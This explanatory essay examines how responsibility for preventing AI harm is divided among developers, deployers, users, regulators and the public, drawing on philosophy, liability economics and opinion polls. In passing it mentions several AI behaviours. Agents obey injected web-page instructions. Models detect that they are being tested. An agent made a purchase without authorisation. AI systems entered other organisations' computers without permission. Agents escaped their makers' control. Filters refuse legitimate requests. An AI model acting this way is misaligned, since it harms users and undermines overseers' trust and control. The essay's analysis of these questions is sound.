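# Who is responsible for preventing unintended harm from AI: developers, regulators, users and the public

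## What responsibility for preventing AI harm means and who could hold it

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are computer programs that learn patterns from large amounts of data and use them to produce text, images, predictions or actions. People use these systems to draft letters, screen applicants, read medical scans and write software, and the systems sometimes cause harm. Responsibility for preventing that harm could lie with the companies that build the systems, the organisations that deploy them, the people who use them, the governments that make the rules, or some mixture. Lawyers, philosophers, engineers and the general public disagree about how to divide it, partly because they use "responsible" to mean several different things.

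### Unintended behaviour and misuse

Unintended behaviour is anything an AI system does that neither its developer nor its user intended. For example, a student asks a chatbot for books on medieval trade, and the reply includes a book that does not exist. Such invented citations are usually called "hallucinations". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, counts them among the basic errors that even very capable systems make. In misuse, the system does what its user wants, and the user deliberately causes harm with it. For example, a fraudster uses AI to clone a woman's voice from her online videos, then phones her father and asks for money.

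When someone misuses an AI system, that person is the culprit, and the dispute about prevention is over how difficult others should have made the misuse. Unintended behaviour may have no culprit, but people may still have foreseen it. Every company that offers a chatbot knows it will sometimes produce false references, although none of them wants it to.

Some harms are intended by one party but not by the others involved. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running code or making purchases, with little supervision of each step. An attacker who wants to cause harm can hide instructions in a web page, and an agent that reads the page may carry them out, even though its developer and user intend no harm. This is called prompt injection. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, faced the same difficulty when they sorted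 AI risks for a survey of specialists. They kept a separate category for dangerous capabilities because one capability can do mass damage through misuse, through a system's pursuit of the wrong goals, or by accident.

### Preventing, blaming and paying

Philosophers usually distinguish forward-looking from backward-looking responsibility. *A Logic-Based Analysis of Responsibility* (2023) describes the first as a duty to bring about some state of affairs in the future, and the second as concerning a state of affairs that someone has already produced. Preventive responsibility is forward-looking because it is a duty to stop harm before it happens. Blame, a judgment that someone is at fault for a harm, is backward-looking. So is liability, a legal duty to pay for a harm, which can exist without blame.

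A party can be legally liable for harm in several ways. It is liable for negligence only if it failed to take reasonable care. In common-law countries such as England and the United States, the injured party must show that the other side owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the harm. Strict liability applies even if the defendant took reasonable care. Vicarious liability makes one party, typically an employer, liable for a wrong that another, typically an employee, committed.

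Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, take a further sense, causal responsibility, from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. They use it to mean only that someone was a cause of what happened. They count as a cause any necessary part of a set of conditions that are together enough to produce the outcome, so a single accident can have a dozen causally responsible parties. To be blamed, a person must also have acted voluntarily, been able to foresee the consequences, and fallen short of a duty or of a standard that others could reasonably expect.

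An imaginary accident from the same work shows how duty, blame and liability can fall on different parties. An operator on shore is steering a crewless cargo ship and sees it heading for another vessel, but the connection drops before any correction reaches the ship. The ship switches to autonomous mode. Because salt has coated its cameras, its collision-avoidance system fails to detect the other vessel, and several sailors die. Suppose the company that designed the cameras had a duty to allow for salt water. The newspapers, looking for a person to blame, choose the operator, who had no means of sending a signal. A court orders the shipowner to pay because the owner's maintenance crew neglected the lenses. Someone who asks "who was responsible?" could be given any of the three as an answer.

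The operator in that story is in what researchers call a moral crumple zone, where the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure that he or she could hardly control. Real cases are less clear-cut. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. A court sentenced the safety driver for endangerment, prosecutors said the company was not criminally liable, and Uber settled the family's civil claim out of court. Porter and colleagues accept that the driver was negligent, but they object that the focus on her drew attention away from earlier failures, including too few protections in the vehicle and a poor safety culture. The opposite worry is the responsibility gap, in which a machine does harm and no person seems fairly responsible for it.

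Preventive duties can also be unfair, even before anything has gone wrong. Porter and colleagues propose that a fair duty should be clear, fit its context, be feasible and not conflict with the holder's other duties. A rule that a person must safely take over a self-driving car in under ten seconds is not feasible. An engineer whose deadline leaves no time for safety work has conflicting duties.

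### The parties and the chain between them

Imagine that a large AI company trains a general-purpose model, meaning one that can do many kinds of task. A software firm uses the model to build a tenant-screening assistant, which it sells to a letting agency. A clerk at the agency asks the assistant to summarise an applicant's references. The summary includes an unpaid debt that does not exist, and the applicant loses the flat.

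A developer is an organisation that trains or builds an AI model or system. Here, the AI company developed the model and the software firm developed the finished product. A deployer puts an AI system into use in a product, service or workplace, and in this case that is chiefly the agency. A user, such as the clerk, gives the system instructions or relies on its output. An affected third party, such as the applicant, is someone harmed by a system they were not using. Regulators are public bodies outside this chain that make or enforce rules for those in it. One organisation can hold several of these roles at once, as an AI company does when it offers its own chatbot to the public.

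Writers disagree on the labels. Under the European Union's AI Act, as quoted in *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), the "provider" is the firm that markets a system under its own name, and the deployer is whoever uses the system "under its authority", except people who use AI for private purposes. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) uses "deployer" for firms like the software company, "user" for firms like the letting agency and "recipient" for the applicant. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states, includes more parties in its 2026 guidance to companies. According to OECD Watch, a network of civil-society groups, the guidance covers suppliers of financing, hardware, data and code as well as businesses that build or use AI.

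The chain is long because training a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so most firms rent or adapt a model that somebody else has trained. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes the result as a supply chain of outsourced models, data and tools. This chain lacks the separable parts and spare capacity that help a manufacturer find, isolate and replace a faulty component. When the assistant invents a debt, the fault may lie in the model, the software firm's instructions to it, the way the agency scanned its documents, or some combination that nobody tested.

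Knowledge is also scattered along the chain. Reed and colleagues point out that the company that trained a model knows how it typically fails but not what customers will do with it. The firms in the middle adapt the model to the setting where harm occurs, but they are often smaller and have less technical skill. The business at the end understands its own work best but may not know about weaknesses that others found earlier. Commercial secrecy prevents some of this knowledge from being shared. In other cases no firm has the knowledge to share, because the risk appears only when two firms' technologies are combined.

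### Where harm can be stopped

The AI company can do a great deal to prevent harm during training, the first stage, when almost no one else can do anything. Its staff and contractors choose the data and can filter out harmful material, private information and dangerous knowledge. They then train the model on this data for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Afterwards they refine it, in part by rewarding outputs they want and penalising outputs they do not. Their choice of what to reward shapes how the model later behaves. One known failure is sycophancy, in which a model affirms a user's harmful beliefs. Firms that use the model later, such as the software firm, can sometimes train it a little more for their own purposes.

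Developers usually alternate between training and testing a model until it meets their specification. They can also hire people to attack the system, a practice known as red-teaming. Regulators can require a test before a product goes on sale. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, for example, provides for what Reed and colleagues describe as effectively a driving test for self-driving vehicles. But systems often do better in tests than in ordinary use, and some models can detect that they are being tested, which makes the results harder to trust. Agents are also difficult to test because their behaviour depends on what they encounter while running.

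At release, the developer decides who may have the model and on what terms. If the developer keeps the model on its own servers, it can watch for problems and cut off access. It permanently gives up that control if it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network), and anyone who downloads them can remove many of the protections. The developer also sets the defaults at release. A built-in safeguard is a protection that is part of the system or its defaults and requires no effort from the user, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests or a coding agent that starts with no internet access.

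Organisations that deploy AI also share responsibility, because they know the setting in which it is used. The agency can decide whether the assistant may reject applicants or only summarise their papers, which files it can open, and which steps need a person's approval. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the work of more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, has a companion report that divides such tasks for AI agents. Under the principle of least privilege, an agent should have only the permissions its current task requires. The agent's developer builds the checks that run before the agent uses a tool. The deployer adjusts the permissions to its own business and decides when the agent must stop and ask. The cloud company that rents out the computers supplies a sealed-off environment to contain mistakes. If the developer does not control where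 the agent runs, part of the work passes to the deployer.

Once the system is in use, the clerk can compare the summary with the original references, decline to rely on it, and report the error. Errors are easy to miss, because false statements can be as fluent and confident as true ones, and people who approve a machine's suggestions all day may stop reading them. Reed and colleagues hold the employer responsible for countering that danger through training and office procedure. The agency can also keep records of what the system did and switch it off, and developers can collect reports of faults and update the product. The applicant can complain, but only if he or she learns that an AI system was involved.

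The stages depend on each other. *LAAF* (2026), a survey of accountability for language-model applications, groups harms by the stage at which they begin and describes how a problem left unaddressed at one stage comes up again at another. Developers therefore combine protections in training, deployment and later monitoring so that the failure of one does less damage, an approach that the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls defence in depth. Missing technology is part of the problem, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* judges that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and it calls for stronger incentives for developers to adopt them.

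### Obligation, capability and causal influence

People usually give one of three reasons for saying that a particular party should have prevented a harm. Saeri and colleagues asked 272 specialists about responsibility for AI risks, using a definition of responsibility that included all three.

Obligation concerns who should take the lead in dealing with a risk. It must come from a source, such as a law, a contract, a job description or ordinary morality, and each source has a different scope. The software firm owes the letting agency whatever it promised in their contract, but the applicant, who didn't sign that contract, can rarely claim anything under it.

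Capability means having the skills and resources to deal with the risk. The AI company can make invented facts rarer in every product that uses its model, which no letting agency could do, but it cannot check one applicant's file and notice that the debt is false. A party that is well placed to prevent one kind of harm may also be unable to prevent another.

Causal influence is the hardest of the three to define, and Saeri and colleagues describe it in two ways. In their introduction, a party has causal influence if it allows the harm to happen by failing to act. In the definition that accompanies their ratings, causal influence is the extent to which a party causes or contributes to the harm. A regulator who never required screening tools to pass a test has plenty of influence under the first description but much less under the second, unless omissions count as contributions, as they do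 for Porter and colleagues.

The grounds for responsibility often apply to different people. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that software companies have in some settings made their customers manage risk, and that this works badly when the customers lack practical control. The clerk has causal influence because she was the last person in a position to catch the invented debt. But she had the capability to catch it only if the agency gave her the original references and enough time to read them.

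## Arguments about who should prevent the harm

Philosophers usually hold people responsible only for what they could control. If a clerk at a letting agency relies on an AI model's inaccurate summary of an applicant's references, the clerk's responsibility depends partly on whether they had the originals to check. The company that trained the model did not control that particular summary either, and some writers conclude that AI systems can leave nobody to hold responsible. Others think that too many people share the responsibility, or that the public blames the wrong person. Economists ask instead who could have avoided the harm at the lowest cost.

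### Learning machines and the responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) begins with ordinary machines. A manufacturer's manual tells the operator what the machine will do in normal use. That knowledge gives the operator control, and anyone who then switches the machine on accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine doesn't behave as the manual describes, the manufacturer is responsible. For example, a man who burns his house down with a normal candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. Sometimes neither party has control. A rover on Mars might fall into a hole while a technician on Earth is steering it through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive. In that case nobody is responsible, and society absorbs the loss through taxes or insurance.

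Matthias expected such cases to become common because of machines that learn while they work. In one of his examples, a lift system adapts to the traffic in an office tower. It learns by trial and error, so errors are unavoidable, and one day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The executive misses a meeting and a good deal of money is lost. The manufacturer might be able to prove that average waiting times will approach the best possible figure, but it could not have predicted that wait. In another example, a robot dog learns to gallop because this saves battery power, and it runs into a child.

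Matthias traces the loss of control through the history of programming. Someone who writes a program line by line can find and correct any mistake in it, but someone who trains a neural network gets a mass of numbers that nobody can read directly, and can discover what the network does only by testing it. If the network keeps learning in use, even the test results go out of date. Since fair responsibility requires knowledge and control, and the makers and operators of these machines have too little of either, he thinks society must either give the machines up, which he considers unrealistic, or accept harms for which it cannot fairly hold anyone responsible.

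The argument depends on what a person has to foresee. The manufacturer could not predict one particular wait, but it knew that long waits would happen. Matthias concedes in a footnote that it might be responsible for selling the lifts without a proper warning. He dismisses statistical knowledge because a low failure rate does not rule out any single failure. That is a reasonable argument about whom to blame for one accident, but a much weaker one against a duty to prevent harm. A company that knows its chatbot invents one reference in fifty can decide whether to release it, whom to warn and how much to spend on lowering the rate, without knowing which reference will be false. If the company fixes the model's weights before release, it can also test the version that people will use, which the lift manufacturer could not do.

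In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) reply that Matthias found only one of four gaps. His is a gap in culpability, where something goes wrong and everyone involved has a legitimate excuse. A gap in moral accountability can arise when a doctor cannot explain to a patient why the software suggested a diagnosis. A gap in public accountability arises when a government contractor cannot or will not say why its program got someone's welfare benefits wrong. The last gap is in active responsibility, their term for the duty to prevent harm and promote good outcomes. People who build or use a system may not realise that they have this duty, or may know it but lack the training or the will to fulfil it. One of the paper's examples is a technology manager who sincerely believes that her products benefit the public and that their effects on privacy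 are not her concern. Such a manager could do harm even with software that does not learn.

Because the gaps have different causes, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci doubt that any single remedy will close them. Engineers can make a system's reasoning easier to inspect, but an explanation that experts extract months after a crash comes too late to prevent it. Lawmakers can make it easier for victims to claim compensation, but a rich company may simply pay, and liability does not cover risky conduct that injures nobody. The two philosophers would instead design the machines, the people around them and the rules they follow as one system under "meaningful human control". The first condition for this, tracking, is that the system responds to the reasons and values of the relevant people. The second, tracing, is that for each relevant action, at least one person in the chain of design and use understands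 what the technology can and cannot do, knows they are answerable for it, and is able to fulfil that role. A self-driving car fails the tracing condition if its managers have the technical knowledge but are not motivated to avoid accidents, while its drivers are motivated but lack the skill.

Tracking also makes it possible to hold more people responsible. For the fatal Uber crash, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci would extend some moral blame to the company, which chose to test features on public roads before they were safe, and to the state authorities, who allowed the tests to attract technology firms.

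Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's proposal resolves Matthias's dilemma only where designers can meet the conditions. They themselves say that some systems may be incompatible with meaningful human control, including those that can reprogram themselves in ways that no longer reflect the reasons of their designers, regulators or users. The dilemma remains for those systems, but Santoni de Sio and Mecacci would hold a manager culpable for deciding to put a car on the road knowing that nobody can adequately predict its behaviour.

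Other philosophers doubt that a gap in blame is a serious problem. Simpson and Müller, whom Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, point out that bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and that society accepts this. They would accept the same from AI if its makers kept the risk as low as technology allows. But it is hard to decide who should set that limit. If engineers set it, they may honestly conclude that they did all anyone could expect, and the public may disagree. Courts have faced this problem in medicine, and have tended to stop relying entirely on doctors' opinions of what counts as negligent. Goetze (2022) accepts that nobody may be blameworthy for what an autonomous system does, but argues that computing professionals must take responsibility for the harm anyway, much as parents pay for a window that their child has broken.

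### Many hands

When many people contribute to a decision, each can escape responsibility for it, even if no learning machine is involved. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to say that any of them is morally responsible for it. Thompson argued that individuals could still be held responsible. He rejected the two usual responses, which assign responsibility by rank or to the group as a whole, and proposed examining what each person did and could have done.

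In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum listed the problem of many hands as one of four barriers to accountability in computing, together with bugs, the habit of blaming the computer, and companies' ownership of software without liability for it. One of her cases was the Therac-25, a computerised radiation-therapy machine of the 1980s, which *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) also describes. When technicians quickly typed a certain wrong sequence of commands, the machine released radiation but displayed an error that implied it had not, so they gave the dose again. There were six known accidents, all massive overdoses. So many people were involved, from programmers to executives, that the responsibility of the few who mattered most was obscured.

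Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, examines excuses that people in organisations make. One is "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have". If that excuses one person, it also excuses every possible replacement, and nobody is responsible for anything the organisation does. Another is ignorance. Thompson argues that, to be responsible, an executive need not have foreseen a subordinate's particular mistake, only that mistakes of that kind were likely. By that standard, the head of an AI company who pays bonuses for releasing products on time does not need to know which safety test an engineer will skip, only that somebody will probably skip one under such pressure. This distinction between predicting an event and anticipating a pattern is also a good answer to Matthias.

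Thompson admits that after an oil spill or a financial crisis, investigators can give each person a fair share of the blame and still find that the shares together seem small beside the damage. He therefore proposes to assign responsibility before anything goes wrong. An organisation would name particular people to monitor its structure and change it, or recommend changes, when they see a dangerous flaw. If they neglect this work, it will be clear whom to blame, even if the disaster has many causes. The overseers need to be both independent and well informed, and Thompson acknowledges that these requirements conflict, because people learn most about an organisation from friends inside it.

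This remedy suits a single AI company better than the chain of firms that produced the tenant-screening assistant. The AI company can appoint someone to oversee how it tests its models, but it has no authority over the software firm or the letting agency. *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* raises the same difficulty for automated cars, which are often made by scattered networks of firms with no clear hierarchy. A regulator or someone else outside the chain would have to name the overseers, or the firms would have to agree on them by contract.

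The many-hands problem also seems worse than it is if one assumes that responsibility is a fixed quantity, so that each new contributor reduces everyone else's share. *Responsibility as an Obstacle to Good Policy* gives a counterexample. Two assassins independently shoot a mayor, and either bullet would have killed her. Each is fully responsible for the death. People often reason as if sharing responsibility reduced it, and experimenters have studied this habit. Such reasoning makes sense for compensation, since the victim should be paid only once and the defendants can split the bill. But preventive duties do not shrink when shared. The software firm can have a full duty to test its assistant for invented debts, and the agency a full duty to check before it rejects anyone, and neither duty excuses the other party from its own.

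### The moral crumple zone

In practice, people often respond to the problem of many hands by blaming whoever was closest to the accident. Elish calls the result a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In this case, though, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of cooling water. The reactor shut down as planned, but a relief valve then stuck open and drained water that the core needed. The backup pipes were useless because someone had left valves closed after a test two days earlier. The control room had no direct gauge of the water level in the core, so the operators inferred it from another tank. That tank stayed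 full, so they decided there was too much water and switched off the remaining pumps. Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* attributed the accident mainly to human error. Yet the clogged pipe had been causing trouble for weeks, and the plant's managers had chosen to keep the reactor running.

In 2009, Air France Flight 447 fell into the Atlantic, killing 228 people. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected and the crew had to fly the aircraft themselves. One pilot pulled the nose up when he should have pushed it down. The other tried to correct this, but neither could feel through the controls what the other was doing. American news reports concentrated on the pilots' loss of control, although Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them on other aircraft. Elish finds it contradictory that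 automation does most of the flying and erodes pilots' skills, while American regulations still make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft. An autopilot also counts as working properly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, so a failed handover can officially be blamed only on the pilot.

Elish accepts that these operators made mistakes. She writes that the operators' actions led to the accident at Three Mile Island and made it worse, and that the Air France pilots should have had the knowledge and time to recover. She also notes that automation has made flying much safer overall. She objects to blame that is out of proportion to control, but doesn't claim that it always happens. After the Therac-25 accidents, for example, the press blamed the computer, not the technicians. The technicians had no way of seeing the fault except through patients' reports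 of pain, and the accidents became widely known only after months of inquiries had traced the error to the manufacturer. Elish therefore expects moral crumple zones mainly in the immediate aftermath of highly publicised accidents.

Her argument is chiefly about blame, but it also matters for prevention. Companies often say a system has a safeguard because a human can step in. If that person lacks the information, time or practice to step in successfully, they provide very little protection but can still be blamed for the harm. According to an essay on AIhub, a website about AI research, operators also quietly and continuously correct a system's errors before they cause harm, and the AI then gets the credit for being reliable.

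### The cheapest avoider

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that accident law should be just and should also minimise the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. On this view, some accidents are too expensive to prevent. Calabresi would make the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could prevent accidents at the least expense, pay for them even if it was not at fault. That party would then have a reason to take every precaution that saves more than it costs. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, similarly calls liability for harm by AI agents a "stick" because the prospect of having to pay deters carelessness.

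Suppose a chatbot has a million users and would cause $10 million of harm a year if nobody took precautions. Its developer can run a filter that removes 80% of the harm for $1 million a year. Each user can also check the chatbot's answers, at a cost of $5 a year in time and trouble. If all users do this, they halve whatever harm remains. The middle column of the table adds the remaining harm to the cost of the precautions. The last column shows the same total if the filter removes only 10% of the harm and checking costs each user only $1.

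| Precautions taken | Filter removes 80%, checks cost $5 | Filter removes 10%, checks cost $1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | $10m | $10m |
| User checks only | $10m | $6m |
| Filter only | $3m | $10m |
| Both | $7m | $6.5m |

With the strong filter, the developer is the cheapest avoider. It spends $1 million, and $2 million of harm remains. If users also checked, they would spend another $5 million to prevent $1 million of that harm. If they checked without the filter, they would spend $5 million to prevent $5 million of harm, which is no better than doing nothing.

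When the filter is weak, the developer is no longer the right party to carry the cost, even though it is as rich as before and knows as much about its model. The typical error might now be a wrong figure about a particular tenant, which a general filter can rarely detect but a clerk can check against a document. User checks cost $1 million and prevent $5 million of harm, while adding the filter would cost another $1 million and prevent only $500,000 more. A rule that always chose the developer would cost society $10 million here instead of $6 million, and a rule that always chose the users would cost $10 million instead of $3 million with the strong filter. One chatbot can produce both kinds of error, so the right party may differ from one harm to the next even for a single product.

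Sometimes both the developer and users should act. With the strong filter running, users' checks would prevent another $1 million of harm, so they are worth making if they cost less than $1 per user. At 50 cents per user, adding the checks lowers the total from $3 million to $2.5 million. The economist Steven Shavell analysed accidents that both sides can help prevent in his 1980 article *Strict Liability versus Negligence*. If the developer had to compensate users for everything, they would have little financial reason to spend the 50 cents. Running the filter would not save the developer any compensation if users had to bear all the losses.

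Two legal rules can give both developers and users a reason to take care. Under negligence, the developer runs the filter to avoid liability, and users check because the remaining losses fall on them. Under strict liability with a defence against careless victims, users check to keep their right to compensation, and the developer runs the filter because it must compensate users who checked. A strict-liability bill for AI would therefore need such a defence wherever the victims' own care makes a difference. Under either rule, a court has to know how much care to expect, which is difficult if the developer keeps the filter's success rate secret or changes the model every few months. Another weakness of negligence is that a developer that has taken reasonable care does not pay for the remaining harm, so it has no reason to count that harm when deciding how widely to release its product.

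Unlike Shavell's victims, the rejected tenant had no way to prevent the harm. The clerk's check would have protected the tenant, so if the law leaves the loss with applicants, even cheap checks save the agency nothing. Courts will also rarely have figures as neat as those in the table. In 1972 Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff suggested an easier question: which party is better placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the answer? This is usually the developer when a flaw appears in every product built on its model, but it is more likely to be the agency when the issue is the use of one assistant on one applicant's file.

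### How much to expect of users

Developers have the advantage of scale, because a single change to a model can protect a million people, including those who are busy, inexperienced or unaware of the danger. A duty on users works only if they carry it out. If only one in five users makes the $1 check in the example with the weak filter, the total is $9.2 million instead of $6 million. Users also sometimes have nothing to check an answer against. Haykel describes how, in April 2025, an AI customer-service agent for the coding assistant Cursor told customers about a nonexistent company policy that allowed only one device per subscription. A careful person would check such a claim by asking the company, and these customers had already done that.

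Matthias adds the more general problem that some systems work faster than people can follow, and others are useful precisely because no expert is available. He discusses a program that looks for lung cancer cells and is meant for rural areas without an experienced pathologist. Requiring an expert to check every result would be safe, but a clinic with such an expert would not need the program.

There are also good reasons to leave a good deal to users, who know their own circumstances. A question about the lethal dose of a common painkiller may come from a nurse, a novelist or someone in despair. Each of them knows why they are asking, but the developer sees only the words and perhaps a little of the conversation, so it has to refuse all three, answer all three or guess. Users also decide what a system can access. In February 2025, according to Haykel, OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43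 of a *Washington Post* reporter's money on eggs without his authorisation. OpenAI's safeguards should have made it ask before any payment, but they failed. The agent could pay only because the reporter had logged it into his grocery account, which gave it access to his payment details. Users who withhold such access have some protection even when the developer's safeguards fail.

Another reason is autonomy. Adults may take risks with their own money, health and time, and a developer that forbids a lawful but risky use replaces their judgment with its own. Matthias's account of the candle partly supports this view, because people who use a tool within its known limits accept the consequences. But that account assumes a manual that describes what the tool will do, and nobody can write one for a general-purpose chatbot. The user therefore takes over only part of the control, and the developer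 has to disclose at least the kinds of failure it knows about. Autonomy is also no defence for harm to others, because the clerk may trust a machine with her own affairs but cannot consent on behalf of the applicant.

A filter that stops dangerous answers will also stop some harmless ones, and the table leaves out that loss. The strong filter in the example leaves society $7 million better off than no precautions, or $7 per user. If it blocks so many legitimate requests that the average user loses more than $7 of value a year, it does more harm than good, although the developer's safety figures would still show an 80% reduction. A developer has a reason to filter too much if it must pay for harm but not for lost usefulness, and too little if it earns money from usefulness and pays nothing for harm.

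A developer can avoid part of this dilemma by turning the filter on by default and letting users turn it off. Without the filter, the chatbot causes an average of $10 of expected harm per user each year, and the filter prevents $8 of it. A chemist who loses $20 worth of work to mistaken refusals would be sensible to turn the filter off if only the chemist bore the added risk. If the $8 of harm falls on other people, the chemist still gains $20 by turning the filter off and has no financial reason to consider their losses.

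## What the public says in surveys

Whom the public holds responsible for AI harm depends a good deal on the question asked. In a British poll about one kind of incident, most respondents held the AI company responsible. When American researchers asked who should deal with the harms of AI in general, respondents named governments about as often as companies. Few people mention users unprompted, but many accept a duty of their own when asked directly.

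### Blame for an incident

In August 2026 the polling company YouGov asked Britons who should be held most accountable for AI systems that had got into other organisations' computers without permission during their makers' internal tests. Most (56%) chose the company that built and deployed the system, while 14% chose the individual researchers or engineers, 8% government or regulators, and 7% the company whose computers the system had entered. Another 14% did not know. Between 55% and 58% of every age group chose the AI company, although the over-65s were more likely than younger people to choose the engineers (21%, against 10–14%).

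This question about blame was fairly easy because one company was both developer and deployer, ran the test itself, and had no customer involved. The result is therefore weak evidence of how Britons would divide the blame among an AI company, a software firm and a letting agency. Respondents who chose the engineers could still hold the company vicariously liable.

YouGov also asked what rules should be in place to prevent such incidents. Among Britons, 64% supported making companies legally liable for damage, 61% supported stricter government regulation of testing, 42% supported independent audits before deployment, and 24% supported self-regulation with voluntary codes. Only 8% held government most responsible for the incidents, but 61% wanted it to regulate testing more strictly. Blame and preventive duties can fall on different parties, so a party's small share of the blame is poor evidence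 that people want it to do little about prevention.

### Who should deal with AI's harms in general

In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) asked more broadly who should address the potential harms of generative AI, meaning AI that produces content such as text and images. Participants answered in their own words. The researchers recruited 960 Americans in August 2025 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Before answering, each participant read one of 24 scenarios about an imaginary chatbot called Waso. In one, a person cooking for a friend with a nut allergy asks Waso for a nut-free recipe. Half of the people given this scenario also read that the recipe contained nuts.

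Regulators and government bodies appeared in 48.9% of the answers and AI companies in 46.7%. Only 11.6% mentioned end users and 7.1% the general public, and few mentioned researchers or auditors. The figures overlap because one answer could name several parties, and 29.5% of participants said that the work should be a joint effort. Participants often thought that the companies were best placed to act and most obliged to ("They built it", one wrote), but that governments would have to make them act. They also wanted governments to deal with scams and job losses.

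The participants were unusually keen on the technology. About 85% had used ChatGPT, compared with 34% of American adults in a national survey, and Li and colleagues do not claim that their sample represents the country. People also cannot assign responsibility for problems they have not thought of. When participants saw only the first half of a scenario and were asked what might go wrong, about a quarter mentioned invented facts and a similar share mentioned other poor output, but very few mentioned how developers collect their data. Perhaps more would have named the companies as responsible if they had known more about what happens before a chatbot reaches the public.

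An earlier survey seems to show the opposite. David, Choung and Seberger (2024), in *Who is responsible?*, asked 525 American adults about the responsibility of individuals, corporations and governments for governing AI. According to Li and colleagues, participants generally gave significantly more responsibility to governments and individuals than to corporations. David and colleagues themselves emphasise that belief in government's responsibility was associated with ethical concerns about AI, and belief in corporations' responsibility with both ethical concerns and trust in AI. They conclude that all three should share the work, which is close to what many of Li and colleagues' participants wrote.

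The word "governance" may account for part of the difference. Making rules for a technology is normally a job for governments and the citizens who elect them, whereas "addressing harms" can include repairing a faulty product, which only its maker can do. The question format matters too, because David and colleagues named individuals in their question, while Li and colleagues' participants had to think of users themselves. Only 11.6% did so, but the others may still think users have duties.

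Gallup (2025), in partnership with the organisation Telescope, surveyed 3,975 American adults between 26 November and 4 December 2024. It asked whether government or business was mainly responsible for reducing five kinds of harm from AI, or whether both were equally responsible. The table uses the results Maese reported in *Americans Use AI in Everyday Products Without Realizing It*, with the missing shares calculated by subtraction.

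| Harm | Mostly government | Both equally | Mostly business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats to national security | 62% | 34% | 4% |
| Spread of false information | 20% | 68% | 12% |
| Violations of data privacy | 19% | 63% | 18% |
| Unauthorised use of a person's likeness | 19% | 62% | 19% |
| Workers losing their jobs | 16% | 52% | 32% |

Americans clearly put government first only for national security. For three of the other harms, more than 60% chose an equal split. For job losses, more chose business than government, perhaps because employers decide whom to dismiss. Some of Li and colleagues' participants, however, wanted governments to deal with job losses through retraining or a universal basic income. These views need not conflict, because employers can avoid dismissing people and governments can support those who are dismissed anyway.

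*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports on a more recent poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, in which about eight in ten American adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. The poll came out in October 2026, after months of news about AI agents that had escaped their makers' control. But the question was about government alone, so someone who thought companies had an even greater duty would have given the same answer.

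### How the choice of answers changes the result

Gallup's table has no column for users because respondents could choose only government, business or both equally. Between 52% and 68% chose "equally" for every harm except national security. In Li and colleagues' study, 29.5% of participants called for a joint effort unprompted. The samples differ, so the question format alone can't explain the gap, but an even split is an easy answer to give when a pollster suggests it. YouGov asked people to choose the party that was *most* accountable, so its results don't show who they would put second.

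Ranking questions record some of what people think about the parties they don't put first, but a headline can easily leave this out. In March 2026 the polling company Verasight asked 1,000 American adults to rank four parties in answer to the question "Who bears the most responsibility for harmful political content generated by AI systems?" Under the title *Few Americans think platforms are responsible for AI content*, Verasight reported that 12% put the platform that carried the content in first place. Another 32% put it second, and someone who ranks a platform second out of four may well think it should have done more.

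Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, surveyed 2,000 American adults in March and April 2025 (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026, *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*). They first asked how important it was for a responsible entity to oversee the most capable AI systems and monitor them for safety. On a ten-point scale, 48% gave it a ten and 78% gave it six or more. They then asked whom people "would trust most to manage and operate" increasingly capable systems. Respondents could choose one answer, and the options included the US government, private firms, a foreign government, a partnership between countries, and a partnership between public and private bodies.

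The most common answer was "none of the above", which Sargent and colleagues treat as expressing no opinion, but someone who had considered every option and trusted none of them could also have chosen it. Among those who picked an arrangement, more than half chose one of the two partnerships. The more importance people attached to monitoring, the more likely they were to prefer a partnership between countries, and the less likely to prefer private firms. But managing and operating a system is different from checking on whoever operates it, and someone who wanted a private firm to run the model and a public agency to inspect it could not express that view in answering this question.

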